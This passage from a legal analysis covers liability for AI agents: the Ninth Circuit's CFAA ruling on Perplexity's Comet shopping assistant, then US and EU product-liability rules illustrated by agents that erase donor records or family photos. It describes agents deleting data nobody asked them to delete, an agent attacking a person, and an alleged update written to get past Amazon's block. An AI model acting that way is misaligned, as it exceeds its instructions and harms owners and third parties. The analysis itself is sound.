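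The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, following a 2021 Supreme Court decision. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) summarizes the rest of their reasoning. Perplexity's servers hadn't entered Amazon's system, because only the browser communicated with it. Perplexity also hadn't entered by using the Assistant as its tool, because the user was the one using it. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. The Assistant couldn't be the intruder either, because the CFAA concerns access by a person and the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool.

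The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so a broad reading in Amazon's case would apply to prosecutions too. If Perplexity's access were illegal, a customer who had allowed it might be guilty of helping.

Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason. The state law defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person gained access or caused it.

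The route the data takes can't settle who is acting on its own. Hackers routinely send commands through other people's computers, and they still access the target. Comet differs because the computer's owner asked for its help and can stop it. The court found that the Assistant depends on the user's direction, so the result is sensible. But the court's emphasis on which server contacted which could mislead companies about what protects them.

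### The two Facebook cases

Amazon had a good precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that brought people's social media accounts together. Its users had agreed to let it use their Facebook accounts, but Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. Power Ventures carried on, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. Amazon had likewise told Perplexity to stop and tried to block it.

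The court distinguished *Power Ventures* in two ways. First, it had mainly considered in that case whether the company had authorisation, and had assumed with little discussion that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. Second, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook, as the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains, whereas Comet's requests came from the user's machine.

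The other case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, came from a lower federal court in 2022. BrandTotal made a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and the judge declined to treat this as accessing Facebook's servers. The Assistant also clicks and types, but the Ninth Circuit thought it mattered more that neither company's servers contacted the website directly.

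Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than that, and the judges did not decide whether the comparison holds.

### What the court left open

The judges decided only what "access" means in the hacking laws, on the facts before them, and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). The result might differ for an agent that acted more independently, or whose maker's servers contacted the website. The judges were also only predicting who would win, and the lower court could revisit that prediction with better evidence.

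Many other laws depend on what a person knew, intended or caused. The law firm Shumaker points out that courts may have to decide separately for each law whose conduct and intentions count.

On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences" (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

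Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The August ruling depends on Perplexity's servers never having contacted Amazon's, so proof that they had would make the hacking claim viable again.

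### What the user takes on

The ruling gives a user's choice of agent some protection, because a website can't readily use the hacking laws to stop a company from supplying a tool that runs on the customer's own machine. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice". EFF, whose description of the system the court had relied on, called the decision right both legally and technically.

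But if the user is the one who enters Amazon's computers, the user may also be the one breaking Amazon's rules. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon did so within weeks when it blocked Muse, an agent from Meta. GeekWire first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Muse's users received a pop-up saying that unauthorised agents violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to.

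Amazon is unlikely to sue someone for letting an agent buy printer paper, because it would struggle to prove any loss. Closing the person's account is much easier, and the person could lose their purchased e-books and films. A business has more to fear from a lawsuit. The data company hiQ won an important Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking, but the lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and an order to stop.

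A user could in theory still face a hacking claim. Someone who uses their own account is probably safe, since the Supreme Court has refused to treat every misuse of permitted access as a crime. The risk would grow if Amazon closed the account and the agent regained access another way.

Amazon alleges that Perplexity decided how Comet would identify itself and wrote the update that got around the barrier. The user would also be responsible for these actions, though most customers would have known nothing about them.

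### How much help makes the maker the actor?

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, raises this problem in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. A court will treat a maker as the one who acts if the maker does enough to help its users, but nobody knows how much help that takes.

Goldman compares two earlier cases. Cablevision offered customers a video recorder that ran on the company's equipment, and a court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy tickets in bulk from Ticketmaster. As Goldman reads the case, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through a range of internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG itself. Goldman asks whether Ticketmaster should have pursued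 only the brokers under the reasoning in Perplexity's case.

Agents already vary widely in how much their makers do. OpenClaw's developers supply a program and take no part in what it does afterwards, most clearly when the owner runs a local model. Perplexity's servers send instructions throughout each task. A fully remote agent runs its own browser in a data centre and contacts the website from the maker's computers, so its actions would be the easiest to treat as the maker's own.

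This gives companies a reason to put the browser on the user's machine and keep the decisions on their servers. WSGR Data Advisor advises toolmakers to avoid connecting their own systems directly to the websites their tools visit. This design gives users some control, because they can watch the browser and close it, but it gives them more legal responsibility than practical control.

A better test would be who chose the conduct the website objects to. A customer who tells an agent to buy 500 concert tickets has chosen to buy them, but if the agent disguises itself because its maker programmed it to, the maker has chosen the disguise. The Ninth Circuit didn't adopt this test, but it fits tort law, where more than one person can be responsible for the same harm.

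### A claim for harm

The hacking ruling doesn't settle who pays when an agent damages something. Suppose a charity volunteer keeps the password to the charity's donor database on their own home computer. The volunteer turns off the agent's sandbox and approval prompts, asks it to clear out some old test data, and goes to bed. The agent finds the password and erases the donor records, and the charity spends $100,000 rebuilding them.

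An American court would mostly apply general rules that predate AI agents. Two newer measures, California's AB 316, which is already law, and the draft federal SAFE AI Act, address AI directly.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What is unsettled for agents at home |
|---|---|---|
| The owner must take reasonable care | established law | what a careful owner does |
| A maker is liable for defective products without proof of carelessness | established for physical goods | whether an agent is a product, and whether lost data counts as damage |
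| Nobody can use the AI's autonomy as a defence (AB 316) | law in California since January 2026 | how much it changes in practice |
| A developer is liable for its model's unintended actions against third parties (SAFE AI Act) | discussion draft | the final wording, and whether Congress will pass it |

### The owner's negligence

To win against the owner, the charity would have to prove that the owner failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Leaving a live database password within reach of an unsupervised agent looks careless. But an owner can turn off the prompts without being careless, for example when the agent runs inside a disposable virtual machine.

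The owner might reply that many people do the same, as the figures for Claude Code's bypass mode suggest. Courts consider common practice, but it isn't a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, which would have warned the crews. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court thought they should have.

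The court should reject any argument by the owner that prompts would have made no difference, even though Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. The court would compare what happened with what a careful owner would have done, and a careful owner would read a request to erase a database before answering it.

The type of loss is a harder problem for the charity. American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial harm, and they have disagreed about whether erased data counts as damaged property. This obstacle would largely disappear if the agent had instead ruined the charity's server by overheating it.

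### What AB 316 changes

AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the sleeping owner nor the maker could therefore escape the charity's claim by blaming the agent alone. This fits the Ninth Circuit's view that an agent is a tool, although the law and the court deal with different questions.

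Under the law, the charity would still have to prove its case, and a defendant may still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. The maker could blame the owner for turning off the protections, and the owner could blame the maker for a model that misread a simple request.

The law bars the argument that the agent acted by itself, but allows the argument that nobody could have predicted what it would do. The line between the two has not been tested, and a good lawyer will try to present the first as the second. A maker will find this difficult when an agent has deleted the wrong things, because makers have published many examples of agents doing so.

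### The product claim against the maker

The charity could also sue the maker for negligence, but strict liability would be easier to prove if it applied, because the charity would have to show a defect rather than carelessness. To use strict liability, it would first have to persuade the court that an agent is a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants, though it suggested that software might be different. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot app. The European Union has defined software as a product, but American courts are still deciding case by case.

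The charity would next have to identify a defect. It could argue that the agent should have refused to erase a live database without confirmation, even in bypass mode, or that the maker should have allowed bypass mode only inside a sandbox. In California, a jury can weigh the danger of a design against the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. The maker would answer that experts need an unrestricted mode and that this owner chose it.

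States differ on how far a maker is liable when someone removes a safety feature. In California, misuse or modification generally excuses a maker completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Using a switch the maker built into the program is unlikely to meet that test. Anthropic has published how often people use its version of such a switch.

New York law protects makers more. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the machine's maker wasn't liable for a defective design, even if it could have foreseen the alteration. But the same court later let a claim proceed over a forklift whose overhead guard was designed to come off.

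Bypass mode resembles the forklift's removable guard. When an owner rewrites OpenClaw's code to delete a check, or retrains a downloaded model to stop it refusing, that is more like cutting a hole in the gate. No court has yet applied these cases to an agent, so the comparison is only a guide.

A strict liability claim against OpenClaw's developers could also fail because strict liability applies to those in the business of supplying products and may not cover volunteers who give code away. Even if the claim succeeded, the developers may have little money to pay a judgment.

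### Warnings and licences

The name `--dangerously-skip-permissions` gives the user fair notice of the risk. A warning like this would help the maker if an owner sued over their own lost files. It would help less if the charity sued, because the charity never received the warning and couldn't have acted on it.

A warning also doesn't excuse a design that the maker could easily have made safer. Anthropic's evidence that people stop reading prompts might count against a maker, because a company that knows its warnings have little effect has more reason to change the product. But New York's highest court held in 1998 that a maker may have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard, even when it isn't liable for the design. A maker that gave no warning would be worse off in either state.

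Licence terms work similarly. The owner accepted them, and courts often enforce limits on a company's liability for financial losses, though less readily when the company was grossly negligent. The charity never accepted the owner's licence, so a disclaimer in it doesn't bind the charity. The terms may also require the owner to repay the maker for claims caused by the owner's use.

If a California jury held both responsible, it would divide the fault between them, say 70% to the owner and 30% to the maker. If the charity's loss counted as property damage, the charity could collect the full $100,000 from the maker, which could then try to recover $70,000 from the owner. If the owner had little money, the maker would bear most of the loss despite being less at fault. If the agent had erased the owner's own files instead, the owner could recover at most 30% of the loss from the maker, and the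 licence might reduce that to nothing.

### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would put more of this burden on model developers by making them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The Act would leave stronger state laws in place, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

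The draft appears to cover the charity's loss, because the charity is a third party and nobody intended the agent to erase its records. The draft might also help someone like Scott Shambaugh, who couldn't identify the owner of the agent that attacked him, if he could find out which company's model wrote the attack. Harm that an owner deliberately ordered would be harder to call unintended.

The draft's effect on owners would depend heavily on whether a developer could reduce its liability by showing that the owner had switched off its safeguards. Without that defence, a developer would pay for risks the owner chose to take, and would have good reason to remove bypass mode or refuse to run its model for an agent without a sandbox. With a complete defence, the charity could be left with a claim against an owner who can't pay. A middle course would keep the developer liable to the charity but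 let it recover a share from the owner, much as California's rules on shared fault already do. Developers would then have some reason to restrict dangerous settings, and owners who wanted them would have a reason to buy insurance.

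## European Union law: what a maker owes when the user changes the settings

The draft SAFE AI Act does not yet settle whether a maker could avoid paying because a user had switched off its safeguards. European law gives a partial answer. The Product Liability Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that makers put on the market from 9 December 2026. It requires makers to compensate private people for some kinds of harm without proof of carelessness, and it limits how far makers can blame somebody else. The Cyber Resilience Act will regulate the settings a program ships with. The AI Act places duties on AI companies and on organisations that use AI, but it does not provide for compensation.

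### Software as a product

The previous directive dates from 1985, and lawyers disputed whether it covered software. The new one defines software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

A person claiming compensation must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

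Few people could prove what went wrong inside a language model, so the Directive makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the maker refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where proof would still be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

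The Directive originally covered products supplied after 9 December, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. Products already on the market stay under the older rules unless a later update changes them so much that they count as new. Coding agents receive frequent updates, and no court has decided how large an update must be to make a product count as new.

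### Which people and which losses

Only private individuals can claim, and only for certain losses.

| What the agent causes | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, or medically recognised psychological harm | yes |
| Damage to a computer the person uses for both work and home | yes |
| Damage to a computer the person uses only for work | no |
| Loss of private files | yes |
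| Loss of files the person also uses for work | no |
| Money sent to the wrong account | no |
| A leak of private messages | no, though data protection law may help |

The charity that lost its donor records in the American example would get nothing, because it is an organisation and the records were for its work. Scott Shambaugh could claim for the attack on him only if it had caused a medically recognised condition, because the list does not include reputational damage. The most important gap for agents is probably lost money. In October 2026, according to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who gave an agent their bank login would bear any losses.

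The Directive covers the cost of recovering or restoring lost files. If a free backup exists, there may be no loss to compensate. If the files are gone for good, the claim is harder to value. Family photos have almost no market price, and the Directive lets each country decide whether to compensate for distress. German law generally allows compensation for non-material harm only where a statute provides for it. A family that can never recover its photos could therefore receive less than one that pays a specialist to restore them.

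Claude Code prompts people to accept responsibility before they first use bypass mode. A maker can't use such an agreement to exclude a private person's claim under the Directive, but could use it as evidence that the person understood the risk.

### When the user has changed the settings

Courts must judge a product's safety partly by its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The Directive gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. The same reasoning could cover a user who approves prompts without reading them. Makers can also foresee that people will use bypass mode, since they build it into the product.

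A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But courts also consider how the maker presents a product, and the public may not expect many safeguards from a mode with "dangerously" in its name.

Much therefore depends on what the claimant identifies as the defect. If it is the missing approval prompt, the maker can answer that the user removed the prompt and got what the warning described. The claim is stronger if the defect is that the agent deleted files nobody had asked it to delete, because turning off the prompts only removed a check on such mistakes. The Directive's introductory text supports this argument. It says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Even so, the public can't expect an agent never to make a mistake, so a court might not treat a single bad deletion as proof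 of a defect.

**Control after the sale.** A maker can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. This defence is much weaker for software. A product stays within the maker's control as long as the maker can supply updates, and during that time the maker remains liable for defects in its software and for a lack of updates needed for safety. Codex and Claude Code therefore remain within their makers' control long after someone installs them. An owner who doesn't install a safety update the maker has supplied may lose some or all of the compensation.

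**Changes made by someone else.** Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it in the course of business, counts as its manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial only if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee.
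- It creates a new danger, changes the existing one or makes it greater.

Using a built-in switch would normally fail the first condition, because the maker should have considered the switch in its assessment. Deleting a safety check from the code could meet both conditions. But an owner who does this at home for their own use does not take on a manufacturer's liability, because they aren't supplying the altered program as a business.

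If the injured person's fault contributed to the damage, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. If a third party's conduct contributed, the maker still owes the injured person the full amount but can try to recover a share from the third party under national law. An owner who turns off the prompts can therefore weaken their own claim against the maker, but not a neighbour's.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and publishing code in an open repository does not by itself count as commercial activity. OpenClaw, which by default runs commands without approval, would probably qualify as long as its developers don't supply it as a business. They would lose the exemption if they charged for it, or if they collected users' personal data for any purpose other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability.

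A company can't rely on the exemption merely because it charges nothing. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app in Austria, thinks a free tool on a company's website would probably fall outside the exemption (*Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A company that builds free software into its own commercial product is also liable for that software's defects, and this could apply to Nvidia with NemoClaw.

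An OpenClaw owner who pays for access to a model might have a claim against the model's supplier. The supplier would reply that its model only proposed the deletion and that OpenClaw's design let the command run unchecked. The Directive gives component makers a similar defence, but nobody has tested it on a language model.

### How far the member states have got

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December. Less than four months before that deadline, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, listed three states that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft legislation, and seven had taken only early steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

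Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in late October, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December.

A family in a country that misses the deadline generally can't use the Directive to sue a private company. The courts there must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but their ability to do so is limited if that law doesn't mention software or data. The family may also be able to claim its loss from the state. For a while, families with the same agent and the same loss could get different results in different countries.

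Member states aren't supposed to make the rules stricter or looser, except in a few areas. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have nevertheless proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumption for technically difficult cases. If it does, the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether that is allowed.

### The Cyber Resilience Act: safe settings at the start

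*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state.

Makers must supply their products "with a secure by default configuration", according to the text on cyberresilienceact.eu. They can agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product, but that exception doesn't cover a program that anyone can download. Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state, which would help an owner who has loosened many permissions and can't remember which ones.

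The Act doesn't mention approval prompts, and a maker might meet the requirement with a sandbox or a classifier instead. But the Act does require products to protect stored data from changes the user has not authorised. If a malicious web page can easily get an agent to delete files under its default settings, the maker will struggle to call those settings secure. It is less clear whether the requirement covers an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake. The maker could argue that the Act deals with cybersecurity, not with a model's mistakes.

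The Act regulates a product's default settings and leaves users a good deal of choice afterwards. For example, automatic security updates must be on by default where appropriate, but users must have an easy way to turn them off. Products must also be able to record security-relevant activity, with an opt-out for users.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These reporting duties also cover products already on the market. Most other duties, including secure defaults, start on 11 December 2027. Until then, claimants cannot use a breach of the defaults rule to support a presumption of defect under the Product Liability Directive.

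Open-source projects have lighter duties. The Act places none on volunteers who contribute code, and it doesn't cover free software that nobody supplies commercially. Foundations and similar bodies that provide lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use count as "stewards". They must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities, but authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules. The requirement for secure defaults doesn't apply to stewards, so a foundation could in principle publish an agent with its approval prompts off. A company that sold a product based on that agent would have to choose safer settings.

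### The AI Act: duties for providers and organisations

The AI Act separates providers, who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, from deployers, who use one. Someone who uses an agent for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so a parent who turns off an agent's approval prompts at home breaches no duty under the Act. The exemption does not cover paid work, though the Act sets few duties for deployers of ordinary agents.

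Providers' duties depend on what the system is for. The Dutch government's answers to parliament covered two of these duties, disclosing information to people who deal with an agent and reducing systemic risks. Providers of general-purpose models must also document their models and inform companies that build on them, and providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a home agent to ask before deleting a file.

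The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or pupils, divide duties between providers and the organisations that use the systems. Providers must design the systems so that a person can oversee and stop them, and must build in automatic logging. Organisations that use them must assign competent people to oversee them, follow the provider's instructions, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. An employer that uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants may take on the provider's duties too, because it has changed the system's purpose.

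Lawmakers have postponed these rules, most of which were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope (2026), a federation of leasing associations, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in other products. Cooley reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

In 2022, the European Commission separately proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people and organisations that lose money or business data to prove claims based on carelessness. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.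 That reply is weak for someone seeking compensation, because the AI Act has no rules on who pays for a loss.

### One photo archive, four versions

Suppose a family in Germany keeps 40,000 photos on a home computer and has no backup. One parent asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent erases all the photos. A specialist charges €1,500 to recover them. Nobody uses the photos for work, and the agent is new enough for the Product Liability Directive to apply.

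In the last version, the archive belongs to a neighbour who stored it on the family's computer while replacing their own. The parent had turned off the approval prompts after a warning.

| Version | Who probably pays if a company supplied the agent | Who probably pays if volunteers supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals were off by default | the company | the family |
| The owner turned them off after a warning | mostly the family | the family |
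| The owner altered the code | the family | the family |
| The archive belonged to a neighbour | the company if the agent was defective, otherwise the owner | the owner |

The family's case is strongest if the safety layer was off by default. Most people would expect a commercial program to ask before erasing thousands of personal files, even if its documentation mentioned the default. The main uncertainty is the missing backup, because a court might consider it careless to keep the only copy of valuable photos where an agent can delete them. If the court reduced the award by a third, the company would pay €1,000.

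**Turned off after a warning.** The company would argue that the owner chose this mode, and that any award should be small because the owner was at fault. The family could reply that asking the agent to free up space did not authorise it to erase the family's photos. A court could reasonably accept either argument, or find a defect and still award very little.

The other parent may have a stronger claim if some of the photos were theirs and they had never touched the agent's settings, because the loss did not result from their own fault. A court can also reduce an award because of the fault of someone the injured person is responsible for. That could include a young child, but usually not a spouse.

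**Altered code.** The owner deleted the check that would have stopped the agent and ran their own copy of the program. The company could show that the version it supplied would have asked for confirmation before acting. If its licence allowed changes, the family might make what looks like a weak argument, that the company had authorised this change and so kept control of the product. General permission to edit a program differs greatly from approval of a particular edit. The family's better argument is that the company's unaltered model still made the bad decision. But the owner removed the check deliberately, and a court might refuse compensation on that ground alone.

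**The neighbour's archive.** The neighbour saw no warning and changed no setting. If the agent was defective, the company would owe the neighbour the full €1,500, even though the owner had turned off the prompts. It could then try to recover some of that from the owner.

The neighbour still has to prove a defect. Courts judge this by what the public at large can expect, so they can't apply a stricter standard just because the victim was an outsider. If bypass mode worked as described and the court found no defect, the neighbour would have to sue the owner for carelessness under ordinary German law. That claim looks fairly strong, because the owner left someone else's only copy within reach of an unsupervised agent.

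The neighbour could have trouble getting evidence. The Directive lets a court order the company to disclose the evidence it has, but its disclosure rules do not apply to people outside the lawsuit. If the only logs are on the owner's computer, the neighbour must rely on national procedure or sue the owner as well, and the owner may have deleted the logs by then.

### What makers have reason to change

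Together, these laws give commercial makers a strong reason to choose safer defaults. A single claim for €1,500 hardly matters to a large company, but a bad default can harm many customers at once, and European law allows approved consumer organisations to bring their claims together. If 10,000 families each lost €1,500, the total would be €15 million. Turning on a prompt, a sandbox or a classifier costs far less. From December 2027, a maker with insecure defaults could also face fines under the Cyber Resilience Act.

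Makers have less reason to lock the settings. An owner who deliberately removes a protection will often recover little, so the maker can leave the switch in place at little extra cost. Claims by outsiders give makers more reason to lock it, because the owner's fault does not reduce those claims. But the Directive doesn't cover many of the losses that an agent is likely to cause outsiders, such as deleted company databases, misdirected payments and damaged reputations. If makers were liable for those losses, more of them might restrict bypass mode.

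A maker would have a much better reason to prevent owners from changing certain checks if its agent controlled cars, heaters or medical devices. The Directive covers physical injury and does not allow member states to cap the compensation.

Liability for missing updates may change makers' behaviour more than locks will. A maker that can update an agent remains liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety, so it has good reason to send fixes quickly and install them automatically. This would encourage fixes like OpenAI's change to Codex after the July deletions. A maker could reduce its liability for later problems by giving up the ability to send updates, but the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to be able to fix vulnerabilities through updates.

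If an update is faulty, as CrowdStrike's was, the maker would be liable for the losses that the Directive covers, which should encourage staged releases. This liability does not give owners a say over changes that work as intended but make the agent less useful to them. The right to turn off automatic security updates gives owners some protection, and an owner who uses it accepts more of the risk. This seems fair as long as the risk is to the owner's own files.

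Makers also have a reason to keep better records, because they may need to prove that an owner turned off the prompts. A log of only the setting and the time it changed would usually be enough. Some companies may instead collect full transcripts because these could help them in other disputes, and owners would lose privacy.

The exemption for free software leaves a gap in these incentives. If commercial makers restrict their agents more tightly, people who dislike this can switch to a free agent with fewer checks, but they will usually have no maker to claim from if it destroys their files. Removing the exemption would expose volunteers to claims they could never pay, and many would probably stop publishing their code. The gap matters most to the neighbour, who has no say in which agent the owner installs and whose compensation may depend entirely on whether the owner can pay.
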